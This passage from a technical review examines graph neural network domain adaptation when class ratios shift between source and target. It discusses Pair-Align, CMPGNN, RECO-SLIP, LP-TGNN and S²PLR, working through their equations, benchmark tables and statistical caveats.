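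Computing γ requires the classes of the target nodes, which are unknown. Pair-Align estimates the weights by extending the confusion-matrix method from nodes to edges. It treats each edge as having a type, which is the pair of classes at its ends, and defines

w_ij = (share of target edges with type ij) / (share of source edges with type ij)

This w refers to edges and isn't the class weight w(y) used for label shift. Let Σ be the table of how often source edges of each true type receive each predicted type, and ν the shares of the predicted types in the target. Then

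Σ w = ν

With k classes there are k² edge types, so Σ has k² rows and k² columns. For 20 classes, that means 400 unknowns.

In Wang and colleagues' graph, 78% of source edges join two class A nodes, 13% join different classes and 9% join two class B nodes. In the target, these shares are 9%, 13% and 78%. Each weight w_ij is the target share divided by the source share, so w_AA = 0.11, w_BB = 9 and w_AB = w_BA = 1. Pair-Align then divides w_ij by α_i, the same ratio for edge ends of class i, to get weights γ_ij that average 1 around nodes of each class. For class A, the share of edge ends falls from 84.8% to 15.2%, so α_A = 0.18, γ_AA = 0.11/0.18 = 0.62 and γ_AB = 1/0.18 = 5.57.

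The other system is the ordinary confusion-matrix equation for nodes,

C β = μ

where β_i is the label-shift weight w(y) for class i. In the example, β is 1/3 for class A and 3 for class B. Pair-Align multiplies each source node's training loss by the β of its class.

Both equations hold only if the final features of each class match between the graphs, which is what the edge weights are supposed to achieve. Pair-Align therefore has to alternate between estimating the weights and training the network:

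1. Set all the edge weights and class weights to 1.
2. Run the GNN on the source graph, multiplying each message by its γ.
3. Update the network to reduce the source classification loss, with each node weighted by β.
4. After a fixed number of epochs, predict class probabilities for both graphs, using the target graph without weights.
5. Solve the two systems for w and β, compute γ from w, and return to step 2.

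The early estimates can be very poor. In the worked example, the first classifier labels the whole target B, so the first solution would put class A's share of the target at zero. Liu and colleagues add a penalty that keeps w and β near 1, similar to the regularised estimator of Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, and report that it is important early in training. They also add a small constant to the share of each edge type before taking ratios, because an edge type with only a few examples could otherwise produce an extreme γ by chance.

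No theorem shows that the alternation reaches the right weights. Each step is a sound basis for the next only if the features have already moved closer together, so the evidence for it is experimental.

### What each weight contributes on citation graphs

To test Pair-Align, Liu and colleagues split a large citation database into six graphs by the country of each paper's authors, with about 377,000 papers in total. The task is to predict where each paper appeared, using 19 venues and one class for everything else. The total variation distance between the class proportions of the US and Chinese graphs is 0.27, which means that 27% of the papers in one would have to change class to match the proportions in the other. Reversing a class ratio from 2:1 to 1:2 gives a distance of 0.33.

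The table gives the accuracy in both directions between the US and China, and the average over all ten transfers from these two countries.

| Method | US to China | China to US | Average of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unadapted GNN | 26.9% | 31.5% | 22.1% |
| DANN | 24.2% | 30.2% | 21.9% |
| IWDAN | 23.4% | 31.7% | 21.6% |
| StruRW | 31.6% | 37.1% | 27.1% |
| Pair-Align, label weights only | 27.0% | 31.2% | 22.7% |
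| Pair-Align, edge weights only | 37.9% | 43.3% | 34.9% |
| Pair-Align, both | 40.1% | 45.2% | 35.6% |

Edge weights alone provide most of the gain, while label weights alone provide almost none. The class ratio still matters in these graphs, but the edge weights γ already include its change through its effect on the neighbours. The label weights β only shift the decision boundary, which can't help much if target nodes of a class have moved to the wrong side of it. The estimate of β is also unreliable until the edge weights have brought the source and target features together. Adding label weights to edge weights raises accuracy by about 2 points in both directions between the US and China, but lowers it from 28.6% to 25.2% from the US to France.

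Liu and colleagues selected every model by its accuracy on 20% of the target nodes, using their true labels, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

### A synthetic test that separates the two shifts

The effect of the class ratio is clearer in their synthetic experiments, which use graphs of 6,000 nodes in three classes. In the source, the classes are equally common, and the edge probabilities are 0.02 within a class and 0.005 between classes. The three targets in the table all have edge probabilities of 0.0075 within a class and 0.00375 between classes, and differ from one another only in class proportions.

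| Method | Equal classes | 50%, 25%, 25% | 10%, 30%, 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unadapted GNN | 88.9% | 61.4% | 61.7% |
| IWDAN | 93.7% | 92.4% | 87.0% |
| StruRW | 92.1% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Pair-Align, label weights only | 88.9% | 61.4% | 67.9% |
| Pair-Align, edge weights only | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.7% |
| Pair-Align, both | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.6% |

The unadapted GNN loses about 27 points when the class proportions change, even though the edge probabilities are the same in all three columns. This happens because changing the proportions also changes the mix of classes among each node's neighbours. In the source, two thirds of a node's neighbours belong to its own class. When one class grows to 50%, a node in either of the smaller classes has 40% of its neighbours in its own class and 40% in the large one, so its neighbours no longer show which of the two it belongs to.

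StruRW also loses 16 to 17 points when the class proportions change, as expected, because its weights ignore class size. Pair-Align loses no points with its edge weights, which work as well alone as with label weights in both unequal targets. These classes are easy to separate once the neighbourhoods match, so a misplaced boundary affects few nodes.

IWDAN does much better here than on the citation graphs. Its weighted matching can compensate for the changed neighbourhoods in a simple graph, but Liu and colleagues think real graphs change in more complicated ways.

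(In their results, "class ratio shift" refers to the mix of classes among a node's neighbours. Two of the synthetic settings with this name have exactly the same class proportions in the source and target.)

### Particle collisions

At the Large Hadron Collider, many protons collide at almost the same moment. Physicists usually want to study the particles from one collision, the leading one, and have to filter out the rest, known as pileup. Detectors can assign charged particles to a collision but not neutral ones. A GNN can classify each neutral particle using the particles near it.

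The pileup level is the average number of other collisions. As it rises, pileup particles make up more of the total, which changes both the class ratio and the neighbourhoods. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for training at one level and testing at another.

| Pileup level | Unadapted | Label weights | Edge weights | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 to 30 | 48.2 | 46.8 | 56.0 | 55.5 |
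| 10 to 50 | 48.7 | 48.5 | 50.8 | 51.4 |
| 30 to 140 | 18.8 | 36.3 | 40.3 | 40.5 |
| 30 to 10 | 64.2 | 67.1 | 58.4 | 68.3 |
| 50 to 10 | 70.1 | 71.2 | 61.0 | 71.2 |
| 140 to 30 | 33.0 | 46.4 | 37.2 | 51.2 |

Edge weights are more useful than label weights when the pileup level rises, but less useful when it falls. Edge weights alone lower the score by 6 points when the level falls from 30 to 10, and by 9 when it falls from 50 to 10. Liu and colleagues explain that high-pileup training data are very unbalanced, so the classifier's preference for the common class does more damage than the changed neighbourhoods. Using both weights is safest, since the result is the best or within a point of the best in every row.

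The label weights β may not explain all of the improvement, because Liu and colleagues found it useful to also weight the loss by the source class proportions for transfers from high to low pileup. The unadapted score for the transfer from 140 to 30 also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29 points over three runs. F1 depends on the class ratio, so scores in different rows aren't comparable.

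Changing the type of particle decay instead of the pileup level left the class ratio and neighbourhoods almost the same, and every version of Pair-Align scored within a point of the unadapted GNN.

Label weights also did well between ACM and DBLP, whose class proportions differ by a total variation distance of 0.34. From ACM to DBLP, accuracy was 57.3% without adaptation, 65.2% with edge weights, 72.4% with label weights and 71.0% with both. But on these graphs Liu and colleagues also added feature matching to Pair-Align, weighting source nodes by class as in IWDAN. IWDAN alone reached 67.0%, so much of the improvement may come from the matching.

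### Adding edges between the graphs

Wang and colleagues argue that edge weights distort the source graph and can damage what the network learns from it. They leave the source graph unchanged and connect target nodes to similar source nodes. A target node's average then includes source nodes, ideally of its own class, which pulls its features towards the ones the classifier was trained on.

In the worked example, a target node of class A has a neighbour average of +0.14 and needs more than +0.35 for the source classifier to label it correctly. Suppose it gains as many source neighbours as it already has target neighbours. If all the new neighbours belong to class A, the average rises to +0.57, which is enough. If only 70% do, it rises to +0.27, which is too low. To exceed +0.35, more than 78% of the new neighbours have to belong to class A.

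Wang and colleagues' method, CMPGNN, chooses the new edges as follows:

1. Before training, use a pretrained GNN to find the 50 most similar source nodes for every target node.
2. Train a link predictor, a small network that estimates whether two nodes have an edge between them, on the edges that already exist.
3. In each epoch, add an edge to every candidate with a predicted probability above 0.94, and use that probability as the edge's weight.
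4. Update the whole system to classify the source nodes correctly, predict edges correctly and make confident predictions on the target.

Another training term keeps each target node's features similar to what they were without the new edges and different from those of other target nodes. Otherwise, every target node could connect to the same few source nodes, and the classifier would give them all the same label.

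CMPGNN never estimates the class ratio. It also doesn't require the overall feature distributions to match, so it avoids the minimum error that unequal class ratios impose on exact matching. But it depends on the link predictor connecting nodes of the same class. Wang and colleagues report that the share of same-class edges rose during training, and that accuracy peaked when this share did. Connecting similar nodes without the trained link predictor did about as well as adding no edges.

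The source graph also has to remain available when the classifier is in use, because the target nodes' features depend on it. Pair-Align needs the source graph only for training.

Wang and colleagues used the 3:1 to 1:3 graph to illustrate the problem and their idea. They first trained UDAGCN, which matches feature distributions between graphs as DANN does. In a plot of the resulting features, target nodes of each class lay among the source nodes of the other class. They then connected similar nodes across the two graphs and averaged the neighbours' features once, without any training. The target nodes of each class moved towards the source nodes of that class, and the two classes separated more clearly. Wang and colleagues give no accuracy for either experiment. They didn't run the full CMPGNN on this graph, so its performance under a controlled change in class ratio is unknown.

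The accuracy figures come from existing graphs, which differ in more than their class mix. One of the six topics is nearly six times as common in ACM as in DBLP. From ACM to DBLP, CMPGNN reached 94.0% accuracy, compared with 76.0% for an unadapted GNN and 92.0% for the best competing method. Over six transfers between citation or blog graphs, it beat the best competitor by 0.3 to 2.3 points. These comparisons did not include Pair-Align.

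They also ran tests on friendship graphs from the streaming site Twitch, where the task is to predict which users use explicit language. The class ratio differs strongly between countries. CMPGNN had the highest AUC in all six transfers, by 0.9 to 4.1 points, but its AUC was only 57% to 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. Wang and colleagues chose AUC because the class ratio changes, but AUC doesn't measure whether the decision threshold suits the new ratio.

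Comparisons between papers are unreliable. StruRW's accuracy from ACM to DBLP is 70.2% in the paper that introduced it, 60.0% in the Pair-Align paper and 89.6% in the CMPGNN paper. The unadapted GNN's accuracy also varies, from 57.3% to 76.0%. Different networks and data splits evidently affect accuracy as much as the choice of method does.

### Graded class proportions within one graph

Chung and colleagues found a simple way to change class proportions by chosen amounts in real graphs. They used two citation graphs, Cora and CiteSeer, and two graphs of products that customers buy together, Computers and Photo. Each graph supplies both domains. For every class, they fix the proportion of its nodes that go to the source and send the rest to the target. They create three levels of shift:

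- **None.** Half of every class goes to the source.
- **Full.** The source gets 10% of some classes and 90% of others. In three of the four graphs, one class is divided evenly.
- **Minor.** The proportions are halfway between the other two levels, so 30% and 70%.

For two classes of equal size, the full shift changes the ratio from 1:9 in the source to 9:1 in the target, which multiplies the odds by 81. The minor shift changes it from 3:7 to 7:3, which multiplies the odds by 5.4. Wang and colleagues' reversal falls between the two, multiplying the odds by 9.

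One more class goes entirely to the target, because the task is to detect nodes from a class that the source doesn't contain. The only training labels are the nodes' domains. One approach is to train a classifier to tell source nodes from target nodes and treat the most target-like ones as new. A changed class ratio makes this unreliable, because if 90% of a familiar class is in the target, the classifier gives its nodes a high score too.

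RECO-SLIP, the method of Chung and colleagues, instead labels as few source nodes as possible "new", while requiring a minimum share of target nodes to receive that label. It also trains the network to predict edges among the remaining target nodes, which helps separate the new category if its members mostly connect to each other. At the full shift, RECO-SLIP had the highest AUC on all four graphs. On Photo, for example, it scored 0.810, while the best alternative scored 0.678.

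Chung and colleagues compared four methods at every level of the graded design and averaged their ranks over the four graphs. The results show how much the rankings depend on the class ratio.

| Method | No shift | Minor shift | Full shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source–target classifier | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.50 |
| SAR-EM | 3.00 | 2.75 | 3.50 |
| PU-GNN | 1.75 | 3.25 | 3.00 |
| RECO-SLIP | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

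SAR-EM estimates how likely each familiar node is to be in the source. PU-GNN, an earlier method designed for graphs, is the best of the four when the class proportions stay the same but the worst after a minor shift.

These ranks don't show how well the methods classify ordinary nodes. The design also avoids the main difficulty of the 3:1 to 1:3 graph. Chung and colleagues divide each class at random between source and target but keep the edges between them, so a node's neighbours include members of both domains. A class therefore has the same expected mix of neighbours in both domains, whatever the proportions. Removing the edges between source and target would make the neighbourhoods change with the class ratio and make these four graphs a useful test for methods such as Pair-Align.

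### Independent comparisons and work from 2026

In *Revisiting, Benchmarking and Understanding Unsupervised Graph Domain Adaptation*, a separate team, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), tested 16 methods under common rules on 74 pairs of graphs. The results varied greatly across data sets. On two transfers between citation graphs, Pair-Align came second to last, with 58.1% and 56.7%. StruRW reached 70.6% and 64.2%, and the best method, A2GNN, reached 76.2% and 74.1%. A2GNN applies more rounds of message passing to the target graph than to the source, and uses no weights of this kind.

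Those citation graphs have the lowest of the benchmark's three grades for a change in class ratio, so they mostly show how Pair-Align performs when its label weights have little to correct. It still has to estimate a weight for every type of edge, and errors in those weights may lower accuracy more than the weighting raises it, just as estimating a class ratio slightly lowers accuracy when the ratio hasn't changed. The benchmark's broader conclusion, that a method has to address differences in structure when two graphs differ greatly, is more favourable to the idea behind Pair-Align.

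*Selectivity Matters* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes SNIP, which removes source nodes whose position in their graph is unusual compared with nodes in the target graph. SNIP measures position by four quantities, including a node's number of neighbours, and compares each with the target average. Across six transfers between citation graphs, adding SNIP raised accuracy by an average of 1.3 points for A2GNN and 3.0 points for AdaGCN, an older method.

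SNIP assumes that p(y|x) is the same in both graphs, which a changed class ratio normally violates. In Wang and colleagues' example, SNIP could even make the mismatch in class ratios worse. If both graphs have N nodes, class A nodes in the source have 0.065N neighbours on average and class B nodes have 0.035N, while target nodes average 0.0575N. Class B's average is further from the target's, so SNIP would remove class B nodes first if it judged by the number of neighbours alone. Class B is already the minority in the source, but it makes up three quarters of the target.

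## From 2025: whole-graph classification with a reversed class ratio

Graph classification assigns one label to a whole graph instead of one to each node. Typically, each graph is a molecule, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges, and the label indicates whether the molecule causes mutations in bacteria. A GNN updates the atoms' features by message passing, then combines them, for instance by summing them, into one list of numbers. A final classifier predicts the label from this list.

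A changed class ratio is a simpler problem in whole-graph classification than in node classification. Molecules aren't connected to one another, so making one class rarer doesn't change the neighbours of any atom. If researchers draw molecules at random within each class, p(x|y) stays fixed, as it does for photographs, and the usual label-shift corrections apply.

In *Bridging Domain Adaptation and Graph Neural Networks*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a reversed class ratio on molecules. Their method, LP-TGNN (Label-Propagation Tensor Graph Neural Network), is meant to extend Cai and colleagues' label propagation from images to graphs.

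### How LP-TGNN uses unlabelled molecules

LP-TGNN has two encoders. One applies message passing to the atoms and bonds, and the other summarises the molecule's overall shape, such as its rings and connected pieces. The network combines their outputs in tensors, which are arrays of numbers with several dimensions. The adaptation step doesn't depend on these encoders and also works with an ordinary GNN. It goes as follows:

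1. Compute the usual classification loss on the labelled source graphs.
2. Assign pseudo-labels to the target graphs as in FixMatch, but with a confidence threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.95.
3. Treat every source graph whose true label equals the pseudo-label as a "neighbour" of the target graph.
4. Compute a consistency loss, which is low if the network gives these neighbours the pseudo-label.
5. Update the network to reduce both losses.

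Apart from a constant factor, the consistency loss is

Σ_j L(ŷ_j)

where j runs over the confident target graphs and ŷ_j is the pseudo-label of graph j. L(c) is the loss for predicting class c, computed on the network's average output for source graphs whose true label is c.

Here, a target molecule's "neighbours" can be any molecules with the right label. They need not resemble it, unlike the neighbours in the theory of Cai and colleagues.

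### Why the consistency loss is close to reweighting

Every target graph with pseudo-label c contributes the same amount, L(c). If n_c is the number of confident target graphs with that pseudo-label, the whole sum becomes

Σ_c n_c × L(c)

The target graphs affect this loss only through the counts n_c, so two target sets made of completely different molecules would give the same loss if their counts were the same. Each pseudo-label also assigns a graph entirely to one class, so a small change in the network's output for a target graph usually doesn't change the loss. Training therefore gets no direct signal about how to represent that graph.

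Reweighting the source loss by w(y) leads to almost the same expression:

Σ_c p_T(c) × (average loss on class c)

LP-TGNN replaces p_T(c) with the counts of confident pseudo-labels, and computes the loss on an average output instead of averaging the losses. Unlike the estimators based on the confusion matrix or EM, it doesn't correct the counts for the classifier's mistakes. This reading is based on the printed formula, and the code used in the experiments may differ.

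A small change to the formula would bring the target graphs in. *CoCo* (2023), an earlier method for classifying whole graphs, uses the same set of neighbours, but its loss for target graph j is

−(average over neighbours i) log [ e^(z_j·z_i/t) / Σ_k e^(z_j·z_k/t) ]

Here z_j and z_i are the features of the target graph and a neighbour, k runs over all source graphs in the batch, and t is a constant. Reducing this loss moves the target graph's own features towards those of source graphs with its pseudo-label and away from the others. The class ratio can still bias the pseudo-labels, because CoCo chooses them by a similarity-weighted vote among the source graphs. If a target graph is equally similar to all the source graphs and positives outnumber negatives two to one, the vote gives "positive" a probability of two thirds.

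### What a threshold of 0.8 does when the ratio reverses

The running example with two normal curves has the same class ratios as the LP-TGNN test, 2:1 in the source and 1:2 in the target. There, an example that the source classifier rates 80% positive passes the threshold for pseudo-labels, even though it has only a 50% chance of being positive in the target. An example rated 60% negative has an 86% chance of being negative, but the threshold excludes it, along with many other negative pseudo-labels that are probably correct.

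As a result, 48% of the confident pseudo-labels are positive at first, although the true share is 33%. Suppose the supervised loss and the consistency loss count equally, and L(c) behaves like an average loss. Positives then have a total weight of 0.667 + 0.482 = 1.15 and negatives 0.333 + 0.518 = 0.85. This moves the cut from −0.35 to −0.15 and raises target accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%. The new classifier produces better pseudo-labels, and further rounds lower their positive share to about 37% and raise accuracy to 83.8%. Reweighting by the true ratio would give 85.5%. The method recovers most of the lost accuracy in this example, but the supervised term keeps the effective class ratio close to 1:1 when it should be 1:2.

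### The MUTAG test

MUTAG contains 188 molecules, of which 125 cause mutations and 63 don't. Wen and colleagues arranged it so that the ratio of negatives to positives was about 1:2 in the source and 2:1 in the target. They compared LP-TGNN with GIN (graph isomorphism network), a GNN that adds up the features of each node's neighbours instead of averaging them. The last column of the table is inferred from the percentages.

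| Model | Target accuracy | Correct graphs, if the target has 47 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GIN with distribution matching | 78.7% | 37 |
| GIN with label propagation | 89.4% | 42 |
| LP-TGNN | 93.6% | 44 |
| LP-TGNN without the consistency loss | 89.4% | 42 |
| LP-TGNN without the supervised loss | 68.1% | 32 |

Wen and colleagues don't give the size of the target, but it seems to be 47 graphs, because all five figures are multiples of 1/47 and 47 is exactly a quarter of 188. A target of 94 would fit only if every count were even. The figures also appear to come from single runs, because an average over several runs would rarely be a whole number of graphs. The paper reports neither repeated runs nor error bars.

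If the target has 47 molecules, the consistency loss added two correct answers. In the most favourable case, it corrected two mistakes and introduced none. If the two models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and both disagreements would favour the same model half the time. Under the same favourable assumption, the five-molecule gap between the two GINs would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and the seven-molecule gap between LP-TGNN and the matched GIN less than 2%. These calculations treat the trained networks as fixed, but retraining them from different random starting points could easily change a few answers.

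The training set was probably small too. If 32 of the 63 negatives are in the target, at most 31 remain for the source, so a 1:2 ratio limits the training set to about 93 molecules.

The score of 68.1% without the supervised loss is what a network would get by labelling every graph negative, since 32 of the 47 graphs are negative. The consistency loss trains only on classes that have confident pseudo-labels, so if all of those labels are negative, the network can minimize the loss by always predicting negative. The supervised loss prevents this because it always includes both classes.

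The distribution-matching result is consistent with the counting argument. Under that argument, if the source and target features matched exactly, the two error rates would add up to at least a third, so a target error of 21.3% would require a source error of at least 12%. Either GIN's source error was at least that high or its features didn't match exactly.

Two baselines are missing: a source-only GIN and a classifier corrected for the new class ratio. Without the first, we can't tell whether label propagation improved on no adaptation or only avoided the damage that matching does when class ratios differ. The nearest substitute is LP-TGNN without its consistency loss, which already makes only five mistakes. The second baseline would have been feasible even with so few molecules. If a classifier is right on 90% of each class, the confusion-matrix estimate of the share of positives has a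 standard error of about 9 percentage points with 47 target examples, and the actual share had moved by 33 points.

### Larger tests on Mutagenicity

Mutagenicity is a separate collection of 4,337 molecules. Researchers often divide it into quarters by edge density, train on one quarter and test on another. Each quarter has about 1,084 molecules, so an accuracy near 70% has a sampling error of only 1.4 points.

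On such a split, Wen and colleagues report an average of 59.4% for GIN with distribution matching and 68.8% for GIN with label propagation. The gap of 9.4 points is far too large to be sampling error. But the comparison again lacks a source-only GIN. *CoCo* supplies one on a similar split, with these averages over twelve transfers:

| Method | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Source-only GIN | 66.3% |
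| CDAN | 66.7% |
| CoCo without its cross-domain loss | 70.0% |
| CoCo | 74.1% |

If the two splits are comparable, label propagation gained about 2.5 points over no adaptation, and most of the 9.4-point gap arose because distribution matching did poorly. CoCo's cross-domain loss, the one that uses the target graphs' features, added 4.1 points.

The split was meant to change the structure of the molecules, but it also changes the class ratio. *Safe-Subspace Pseudo-Label Refinement for Source-Free Graph Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the proportions for three of the quarters: class 0 makes up 66.7% of M1, 57.0% of M2 and 46.4% of M3. In CoCo's results, the method MetaAlign scores exactly these percentages on the three quarters, whichever quarter it trained on, so it evidently assigned every molecule to class 0. It always scores 51.4% on M0, which implies that class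 0 makes up 51.4% of that quarter.

Two reduced versions of LP-TGNN, one without the supervised loss and one without the consistency loss, show the same pattern on Mutagenicity. Their scores imply that always choosing the target's more common class would average 59.6% in Wen and colleagues' split, so the matched GIN, at 59.4%, does no better than a classifier that ignores the molecules.

Raw accuracies on different quarters are also misleading because the class ratios differ. Always choosing the more common class would give 66.7% on M1 and 53.6% on M3. When trained on M0, source-only GIN scores 72.3% on M1 and 56.6% on M3, which makes M1 look much easier, but these scores are only 5.6 and 3.0 points above that baseline. CoCo's are 11.0 and 13.0 points above it.

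These results don't isolate the effect of the class ratio. The largest shift, from M1 to M3, has a total variation distance of 0.20, compared with about 0.33 in the MUTAG test. Density also changes between M1 and M3. A test of the class ratio alone would keep density fixed and resample the classes within one quarter.

### Transfers between collections

Wen and colleagues also tested transfers between related collections, using one pair of protein collections, where the task is to recognise enzymes, and two pairs of collections of drug-like molecules. They report that LP-TGNN beat the baselines by a notable margin across their benchmarks. For these transfers they reused the baseline figures from the CoCo paper, many of which look like one-class predictions. For example, the CoCo paper reports results for ten methods trained on COX2_MD and tested on its partner collection COX2. Five of them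 score 78.2%, or 365 correct answers out of 467 molecules, and CoCo scores 79.0%, or 369.

In the opposite direction, three methods score exactly 51.2%. If these repeated scores come from predicting only one class, the larger class makes up about half of COX2_MD and over three quarters of COX2. The transfer from COX2_MD to COX2 is then partly a test of a changed class ratio, although nobody presents it as one. A classifier could score 78.2% there without recognising any molecules of the rarer class. The baselines are also unstable, with GIN scoring 78.2% on this transfer in CoCo's results but only 55.6% in those of Wang and colleagues.

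### Are confident pseudo-labels correct?

*Nested Graph Pseudo-Label Refinement for Noisy Label* (2025) warns that wrong pseudo-labels can spread through message passing and reinforce themselves. When the label belongs to a whole molecule, errors must spread less directly, because message passing carries atom features, not labels. A wrong pseudo-label can still affect predictions for other molecules by changing the weights the network uses for all of them.

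Wang and colleagues measured how often such labels are wrong. Their method, S²PLR, adapts a trained classifier without access to the source graphs. Three different source networks predict each target graph's class, and S²PLR keeps the graphs on which the networks largely agree and their average prediction is confident. It then finds each kept graph's nearest neighbours in the target, using features learned without labels, and keeps the pseudo-label only if enough neighbours have the same confident label. For the remaining graphs, S²PLR encourages confident predictions but penalises those that move far from the source networks' average.

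The theory behind this gives a limit on the error. If a pseudo-label has confidence of at least τ, the chance that it is wrong is at most

1 − τ + β

where β is the most by which the label's probability can be lower in the target than the source model indicates. Reversing the ratio from 2:1 to 1:2 makes β 0.3 at a threshold of 0.8 for a calibrated classifier, so the limit is 50%, which is no guarantee with two classes. At 0.95, β is about 0.12 and the limit is 17%. However, as the earlier example for FixMatch showed, a stricter threshold can skew the mix of pseudo-labels further towards the class that was common in the source.

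On Mutagenicity, S²PLR selected between 16% and 30% of the target graphs. The table compares the class proportions among the selected graphs with the true proportions. The dataset is split into quarters by number of nodes or edges, and all transfers start from M0. Precision is the share of "class 1" pseudo-labels that are correct.

| Split and target | Class 0, whole target | Class 0, selected pseudo-labels | Precision of class 1 labels |
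| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nodes, M1 | 67.3% | 76.2% | 85.0% |
| Nodes, M2 | 59.9% | 71.3% | 80.9% |
| Nodes, M3 | 46.7% | 37.3% | 71.7% |
| Edges, M1 | 66.7% | 75.3% | 86.3% |
| Edges, M2 | 57.0% | 56.7% | 93.3% |
| Edges, M3 | 46.4% | 46.7% | 76.4% |

In four of the six transfers, the larger class's share of the selected labels is 9 to 11 points too high. The neighbour check may contribute to this, since members of the larger class have more neighbours of their own class to confirm their labels. A method that uses pseudo-label counts as class weights, as LP-TGNN's formula does, would then overcorrect for the new class ratio.

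In the last row, by contrast, nearly a quarter of the class 1 labels are wrong, but the proportions are almost exactly right because mistakes in the two directions cancel out. These errors would hardly affect a method that uses only the counts, but they would harm one that trains on the individual labels. Wang and colleagues found that some of the confident mistakes were class 0 molecules with dense or branched parts that resembled class 1 molecules in the source.

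The paper's summary figure for the split by nodes, a precision of 92.5%, comes only from the transfer to M1. On M3, the precision of all selected labels works out to 73%.

S²PLR averaged 72.1% over all the transfers, on several data sets, against 69.2% for the best competitor. Much of its advantage depends on three different source networks. On the six Mutagenicity transfers in the table, it averaged 71.1% with three networks but 68.5% with one, below the 69.3% that GALA, an older method, averaged with one. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over five runs, but the standard deviations on this split by edges were still 1.4 to 2.1 points. The four-point gain from LP-TGNN's consistency loss on MUTAG apparently comes from one run on a target less than a twentieth as large.

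### Matching structure instead of features

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DSBD*, argue that matching features isn't enough when the two domains' graphs have different structures. Their method creates a small set of artificial labelled graphs and adjusts them so that a network trained on them classifies the source correctly and the graphs' structure resembles the target's. It matches the artificial graphs to the target on the mean and standard deviation of the number of neighbours per node, the density of edges, the frequency of triangles, and how smoothly node features vary along the edges. It then trains a new network on the artificial graphs alone.

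This can bring back the problem with distribution matching. The structural loss compares every artificial graph with every target graph, regardless of class, and averages the squared differences. For each statistic, that average is lowest when every artificial graph's value equals the target mean. Suppose atoms have 2.0 neighbours on average in class A molecules and 2.4 in class B molecules. The loss then pulls the artificial graphs of both classes towards 2.13 if class A is twice as common in the target, and towards 2.27 if class B is. A change in the class ratio alone would therefore alter the artificial graphs. The classification loss on source graphs counteracts this, but it has no information about the target's class ratio.
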